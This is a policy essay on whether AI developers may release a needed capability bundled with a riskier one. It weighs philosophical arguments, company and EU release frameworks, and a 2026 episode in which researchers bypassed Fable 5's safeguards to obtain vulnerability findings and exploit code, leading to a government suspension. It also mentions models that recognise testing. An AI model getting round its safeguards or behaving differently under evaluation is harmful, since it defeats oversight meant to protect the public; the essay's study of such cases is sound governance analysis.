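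Pummer concludes that some acts are wrong but conditionally permitted. The bystander ought to save everyone or no one, but if she is not going to save everyone, she may do the next best thing or nothing. On this view, the developer ought to release A alone or nothing. If it is not going to release A alone, it may ship the package, though doing so is still wrong because releasing A alone would be better. So neither Horton's answer nor Pummer's favours releasing nothing when the developer is willing to help.

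These answers apply only partly to product releases, because component B may hurt people who were safe, whereas saving one child does not hurt the other, who was already in danger. Pummer's earlier article on charitable giving, *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), explicitly sets aside acts that cause harm or infringe rights. Suppose the bystander can save a child by a route that brings a wall down on a passer-by, or by an equally easy route that hurts nobody. If she refuses to take the safe route, it is much less clear that she may take the harmful one, because the passer-by can object that she had no need to injure him.

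Pummer's conditional permission is thus most convincing when B's risks fall on users who know about and accept them. When B endangers outsiders and the developer could easily leave it out, the developer may have to either release the package without B or release nothing. Even then, releasing the full package might be better than releasing nothing if the benefit is very large, just as most people would prefer a rescuer who saves a hundred children but carelessly breaks a man's leg to one who stays at home.

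It is also doubtful that a developer is always free to release nothing. The bystander is free to do nothing because of what she would lose by helping. In Pummer's example, someone may refuse to save a drowning child if he would lose both legs, but not if he would only muddy his shoes. A company that has already built a product and expects to profit from it may be closer to the second case. It could still have good reasons to wait, such as doubts about safety, but a wish to avoid criticism is a weaker reason. Pummer treats it as a separate problem when someone saves nobody merely to avoid saving only one, and a company that withholds a product only because critics would attack the package is in a similar position.

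### A necessity of the developer's own making

A developer may lack a less harmful option today because of something it did years ago. Suppose a man promises his only van to two friends for the same morning. He will have to break at least one promise, and having only one van doesn't excuse him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a moral dilemma as, at the least, a conflict between moral requirements. In *The Theory of Morality* (1977), Alan Donagan took from Aquinas a distinction between dilemmas that people create by their own wrongdoing and dilemmas that they face through no fault of their own. He accepted that wrongdoers can leave themselves with no permissible choice, but he denied that a sound morality could leave an innocent person in that position. Other philosophers disagree, citing cases such as one in which a captor forces a parent to choose which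 of two children will live.

On Donagan's view, a developer that has no better option and is not to blame for the coupling between the needed and riskier capabilities must have some permissible course of action. A developer that wrongfully created the coupling may have none. It may now have no other way to meet the need, but that does not justify the earlier choice that removed its other options.

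Whether an earlier choice was wrong depends partly on what the developer could have known at the time and what drawbacks the alternative had. A bad outcome alone does not make the choice wrong. In the 1940s, the makers of whooping cough vaccine had no purified version to offer instead of whole bacteria. An AI developer that trains on unfiltered virology papers today has less excuse, because researchers have shown in smaller models that filtering can keep much of that knowledge out. But no one has shown how to train a model to repair software without also teaching it to attack software, so a developer is not at fault for failing to do that.

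Releasing the package may be the right choice now, even though the developer is to blame for having to make that choice. If one of the man's friends needs the van to reach a hospital, he should lend it to her, even though he should never have made the second promise. People who need A did not design the product, and withholding it to penalise the developer would penalise them too.

Because the developer is at fault, it has a stronger duty to pay for separating the capabilities, even if that is expensive, and to compensate people whom the package harms in the meantime. The excuse of having no alternative also weakens with time. If a company truthfully gives that excuse at the first release and repeats it a year later, it has to explain what it has done since.

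### The people who bear the risk

Consent can justify risks that a favourable balance of benefits cannot. A doctor may perform dangerous surgery on a patient who accepts it, but not on one who refuses, even if the odds are the same. Users who understand B and choose it can't complain that the developer exposed them to its risks. But the owner of an attacked server has not agreed to the risk they face, and neither has a child who catches a vaccine-derived poliovirus from a vaccinated neighbour.

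Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) gives the statistical expectation of unwanted events as one common technical meaning of risk. That figure can be the same whether the people in danger share in the benefit or get nothing. Hansson discusses this difference in a chapter on fair exchanges of risk in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013).

Hansson starts from a right not to have others put us at risk. The right can't be absolute, because an absolute right would forbid driving near other people. He holds that it gives way when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Pedestrians, for example, accept some danger from other people's cars and benefit from ambulances and deliveries. If they didn't benefit, the right would still hold, even if drivers gained more than pedestrians lost.

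Consider a million server owners, each with a 2% chance of a break-in every year. A public release of a model that finds flaws would halve the risk for 900,000 of them, who can install the repairs. The other 100,000 run old equipment that nobody repairs any more, and attackers with the model would triple their risk. Gated access would produce fewer repairs but leave the owners of old equipment no worse off than before. These figures are invented:

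| Owners | Break-ins with no release | Break-ins with a public release | Break-ins with gated access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 who can install repairs | 18,000 | 9,000 | 13,500 |
| 100,000 who cannot | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 15,000 | 15,500 |

The public release leads to the fewest break-ins, but it does so by exposing 100,000 people to a greater danger that brings them no benefit. By Hansson's standard, they have a complaint. Gated access leaves nobody worse off than no release would, but it leads to 500 more break-ins a year than the public release.

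Someone who judges by totals will reply that those 500 victims matter too. They did not agree to go without the repairs, and a developer that chooses gated access knows that more people will suffer. The objection is stronger against releasing nothing, which would leave 5,000 more victims than the public release. Refusing a risky package also leaves victims, even if they are harder to identify than those the package would harm.

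Defenders of the right against risk can answer that criminals endanger the 500 through flaws that already exist, while the public release would create a new danger for the 100,000. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. This answer is persuasive if gated access would lead to 500 more break-ins, but it would be much less so if the number were 50,000. Hansson can treat the two cases differently because the right he defends can be overridden.

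A developer can also make the public release fairer without giving up its benefits. It could pay for protection or replacement equipment for the 100,000 owners, so that they gain from the release too. If the developer can't do this, it matters whether the same people lose each time. An owner who is worse off after one release may be better off after the next three and so gain overall, but a rural hospital that can never afford new equipment would lose every time.

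## Who decides, and who must show that separation is impossible

The developer usually decides whether to release the product. It usually also estimates how badly people need it, runs the experiments on separating the riskier part, and earns money if the release goes ahead. A rural hospital has no say, even if every release leaves it worse off.

In the earlier package, component A brings 90 a year in benefit and component B does 35 in harm. Suppose the developer collects a fifth of the benefit as revenue and bears a twentieth of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers, so it gains 18 a year and loses 1.75. Removing B would save society 35 a year but save the developer only 1.75, so a developer that considered only its own finances would spend no more than 1.75 a year trying to remove it. If B's harm rose to 200, the release would leave society 110 a year worse off, but the developer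 would still make 8.

Developers sometimes put other concerns ahead of profit. Anthropic, for example, held back Claude Mythos Preview although its safety policy did not require it to. Developers also understand their models better than anyone else. But they would have to pay to separate the capabilities, so they have a reason to say that separation is impossible, and outsiders rarely have the means to check. Officials have a reason to favor delay, because the public will blame them for an attack they could have prevented, but hardly anyone will notice the flaws that went unrepaired because they delayed a model.

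The burden of proof determines who wins when the evidence is inconclusive, as evidence about separation often is. The maker of a combination drug has to show the FDA that each drug contributes. In the Microsoft case, the government first had to show that the design of Windows harmed competition. Microsoft then had to justify the design, and the government had to rebut that justification. Microsoft lost on the points for which it gave no specific reason.

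A developer cannot prove that two capabilities will never be separable, but it can show which separation methods it tried, how much of the needed capability each one destroyed, and why it did not try the others.

### Two company policies and a European code

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written rules for their own releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July 8, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

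The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the code and a California law on advanced AI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU code |
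|---|---|---|---|
| What the decision covers | A deployment, meaning a model with its safeguards and terms of access | All public models, in a report every three to six months, with extra analysis of a much more capable one | A model before it goes on the EU market, and later changes to it |
| Who has the final say | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The developer, though the European Commission can demand changes or a withdrawal |
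| What the developer has to show | That safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks | That each major risk is acceptable, with a margin for error |
| What the public sees | Test results, safeguards and reasons, with some parts removed | The report, with each removal disclosed | A summary where it helps to reduce the risks; the full report goes to the EU's AI Office |

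None of these rules requires the developer to show that it could not have left out the riskier capability. OpenAI lists data filtering and unlearning among the safeguards it might use, and the European code also mentions filtering. A developer that has never tried either can still comply if its other safeguards are good enough. By contrast, the EU's rule on security updates requires manufacturers to separate repairs from new functions wherever that is technically feasible.

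### Thresholds for capabilities, decisions about releases

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. To find out whether a model has reached either one, the company tests a version that rarely refuses requests, with the best available tools. It treats the result as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. A model over the High threshold may still go on sale, but OpenAI needs safeguards for it, and a separate report assesses whether they are good enough for the planned deployment.

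Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why both steps are necessary. They have the same weights, so a test without safeguards would give the same result for both, but only Fable 5 was fit for public release. Similarly, under OpenAI's framework, if the company decides to publish an existing model's weights or let customers retrain them, it must reassess the model where the old report no longer applies.

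A threshold also helps only with the capabilities somebody has listed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, yet the table of thresholds in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore made its most prominent decisions to restrict a model at its own discretion, without the policy requiring them.

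OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, and its rule for Critical models was to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a usual part of such policies. When OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, it paused some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

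In a single post on September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, set out the safeguards such a model needed, and declared Astra's sufficient. The pauses were real and expensive, but the company wrote the standard while it had a nearly finished model waiting, and then judged for itself whether Astra met it. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected that the 2025 text specified no level of assurance for safeguards and so was not much of a commitment.

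OpenAI has since tightened the process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case would be a natural place to explain why a riskier capability could not be separated from the needed one.

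### Where benefits count

In each risk report, Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the model's benefits justify the dangers it has identified. This is the whole-package test. Anthropic does not have to compare the model with a version that lacks the dangerous capability, so a more useful model can pass despite more avoidable harm.

OpenAI's internal reviewers consider how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work and what risk other companies' models already pose. They don't consider its benefits, so a hospital's urgent need for the model doesn't raise the level of risk they may recommend. OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains, but the framework has no method for deciding how much weight they should give to benefits when they do.

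The framework also applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even the CrowdStrike failure would have fallen far below that level.

Under the European code, a developer has to judge whether the risk itself is acceptable, and a large benefit cannot make up for an unacceptable risk. This prevents a company from using an urgent need to excuse a danger, but it also leaves out the harm that withholding a model can cause, for example when criminals are already exploiting flaws that the model could help repair.

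Both company policies address competition. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first be confident that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve the risk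 report.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, replies that Anthropic should at least try very hard to do what it wants everyone to be required to do. The company's argument explains why it might be unwilling to stop for years while others continue, but it is a weaker reason not to delay one release by a month to test whether a dangerous capability can be removed.

### Checks inside and outside the company

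At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and may reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Outsiders can see little of such arrangements. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that did much of this assessment. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Readers of the published framework could not have told who was right, because the framework sets out the advisory group's role but leaves staffing to management.

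At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the trust. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the report's public version. The trust can also request a review at any time.

Reviewers chosen by Anthropic may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on such companies. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after a release. Anthropic hopes reviews will finish earlier in future.

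Signatories of the European code generally have to bring in independent evaluators. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. They send their report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The office can examine the evidence and intervene afterwards, but it doesn't license the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules for such models.

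In all these arrangements, the developer gathers the evidence and makes the first decision. The arrangements differ in who can see that evidence and who can overturn the decision.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released both models on June 9 and received an export-control order covering them at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

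The law firm Steptoe explains that foreigners inside the United States were affected because of the rules on "deemed exports". Under these rules, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's home country, even if the access happens in the United States. Anthropic would have needed licences for all of its foreign users, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough.

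CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Vetting did not keep Mythos 5 available, probably because Anthropic had approved whole organisations, many of which employ foreign engineers.

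#### The reported bypass

Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. With certain requests, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Steptoe, citing Axios, reports that Amazon warned the White House and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter to Anthropic. There was a reasonable case for acting quickly, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos 5's capabilities from the public, and someone had bypassed part of them within days. Officials could not be sure the same method would fail on more dangerous requests. The administration had support from both parties. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, agreed with it and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems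 "very concerning."

Anthropic replied that the method worked only on a narrow set of requests and had exposed nothing unique to Mythos. The other models it tested, including the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic also complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It argued that if a narrow bypass was enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything, since all current safeguards have such gaps.

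The comparison with other models is the most useful evidence in the dispute. If it is accurate, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 went offline, at least for attacks using this method. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of revenue at stake. The comparison also tested what the method had already produced, while the officials may have worried about what a more persistent user could get from it.

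Outside critics objected to the form of the order as well as its basis. Steptoe quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the deemed-export controls "just absurd". A group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

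Nationality was a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. The order barred a French engineer repairing hospital software but not an American criminal. The government was worried about a capability but restricted a group of people with no particular connection to it.

#### How the models came back

On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, the public version, but could return first because the government could approve its users in advance. Officials lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

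Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported method almost every time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users found the model too restrictive even before the ban.

Anthropic and the government could settle their dispute in a way that hurt programmers who took no part in it. If Anthropic was right that the method reached only routine defensive work, those programmers lost some of the model's usefulness for very little added safety. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found both "extraordinarily strong". That makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified a complete withdrawal.

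According to Anthropic, the US government and several other organisations had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. President Trump had also signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on June 2. Neither the tests nor the order gave the company and officials an agreed way to respond to a bypass discovered after release.

After the ban, Anthropic promised to give designated officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly and to assign staff and computing power to joint research. These commitments let officials object before a release, but they are one company's promises and give nobody a veto. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, which would also protect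 developers from orders like the June 12 one.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A government can respond less crudely to a faulty safeguard if it has already agreed with the developer on how to change the safeguard. The FDA makes such agreements for medical devices that contain AI. Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

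The FDA's guidance on AI devices sets out three parts of a plan:

- A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make.
- A modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each change and deliver the update, including the results a change must achieve.
- An impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, weighs that change's benefits and risks, and considers how the changes would affect one another and what they would do together.

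In an example the FDA has used, software in an intensive-care unit monitors a patient's vital signs and raises an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms. Under the protocol, the manufacturer can release the new version if it catches at least as many real emergencies as the old one. Otherwise, the hospital keeps the old version.

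Suppose the retrained software can also predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead. The manufacturer needs another approval before advertising this, because the plan covered reducing false alarms, not adding a new kind of prediction.

Under the plan, each change has to pass its own test, so a valuable improvement can't get a harmful one released. The manufacturer also has to examine the changes together, which might reveal an interaction like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof throughout and has to accept the tests before it knows the results.

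### Whether this could work for general-purpose models

A new language model would fit badly into such a plan. The intensive-care software has one purpose, so the FDA can define good performance. People use a general-purpose model for law, biology, programming and conversation, and a change that improves one use may make another more dangerous. Its developer also can't list in advance everything that training will change. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models to predict how viral shells assemble, and a plan written beforehand would probably have had no test for that ability.

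The approach is more promising for changes to the system around a finished model, such as a new classifier, a new group of approved users or a change in the standing instructions. A developer can describe each change as a separate modification and can undo it if the model is hosted.

Under an agreed plan for its August update to Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic might have had to show that the classifier blocked fewer harmless medical questions and still caught dangerous ones. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3,000 dangerous requests and no misses to show with 95% confidence that the classifier missed fewer than 1 in 1,000. The requests would also have to resemble those of real attackers, including disguised ones.

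Testing Fable 5.2 on a fixed set of dangerous requests held by someone else would also show whether it blocks fewer cyber requests because it mistakenly blocks fewer harmless ones or because its protection is weaker.

A plan could also cover the response to a bypass. After the export-control order, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The proposal has four criteria:

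- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

If officials and developers had agreed in advance how to respond to each level, they could have argued in June about where Amazon's finding belonged on the scale. A low score might have required a new classifier within days, and a high one an immediate suspension. But the companies that draft the scale have an interest in making most bypasses look minor, so an outside body would have to set the levels or at least approve them.

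Another difficulty is that the FDA judges the original device safe and effective before any planned change takes place, but no US agency makes a comparable decision about a general-purpose model. A change control plan could therefore keep an update from making a model worse, but it would not settle whether the developer should have released the model at all.

### What outside auditors could check

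Auditors could begin by checking what the developer now reports about itself. They could confirm that the model on sale is the one the company tested, with the same safeguards switched on. They could repeat important tests, add secret ones, and examine a sample of blocked and permitted requests. They could also compare the full safety report with the public version to see whether the company removed anything that would change a reader's mind.

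Outside reviewers need to check the substance of a company's decisions as well as its procedure. Anthropic already plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its policy, but not of whether its decisions were sound. Its page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) describes a 2024 internal review that found four shortfalls, including that one set of tests was finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anyone checking dates could have found the delay, but only someone who understood the tests could have noticed the missing techniques. Those mattered more, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

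To check a claim that two capabilities can't be separated, an auditor would need different evidence:

- records of what the developer tried and when, including experiments that failed;
- the needed and the riskier skill, each measured before and after every attempt;
- the cost and expected delay of the methods it did not try;
- tests of the alternatives, such as an older model, gated access or a version for narrower use.

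Anthropic's unexplained attempt to weaken the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7 would have been a good case for such a review. An auditor could have compared versions of the model trained with and without the attempted change, then reported whether the cyber skills had fallen and which other skills had fallen with them, without revealing the method to attackers.

Auditors can more easily refute a claim that separation is impossible than confirm it. If they filter a small model's training data and the model keeps its medical knowledge but loses the dangerous part, the developer has to explain why the same method wouldn't work at full size. If their attempt fails, a better method may still exist. They might also need a lot of computing power, since results from small models don't always carry over to large ones.

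Some judgements would remain uncertain even with full access. Auditors cannot reliably forecast how many criminals will misuse a model or how many flaws defenders will use it to repair. Models that can tell when they are being tested are as much a problem for auditors as for developers. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards that define good evidence and set minimum safeguards. Agreed standards would make audits easier to compare, but somebody would still have to decide how much uncertainty is tolerable.

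The developer should not decide alone whether to release the capabilities together when the people at risk are not its customers. In one workable arrangement, the developer would propose a release and show that it had seriously tried to separate the capabilities, and an independent body with access to the evidence would judge whether it had done enough. A government that wanted to withdraw a model already in use would have to give its reasons, confidentially if necessary, and let someone else review them quickly.

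If the developer fails to show that separation is impossible, refusing the release may hurt people who need the product. The reviewer could instead permit it for six months, to vetted users only, and require new evidence on separation before renewing the permission. The developer would then lose money by delaying work on separation.
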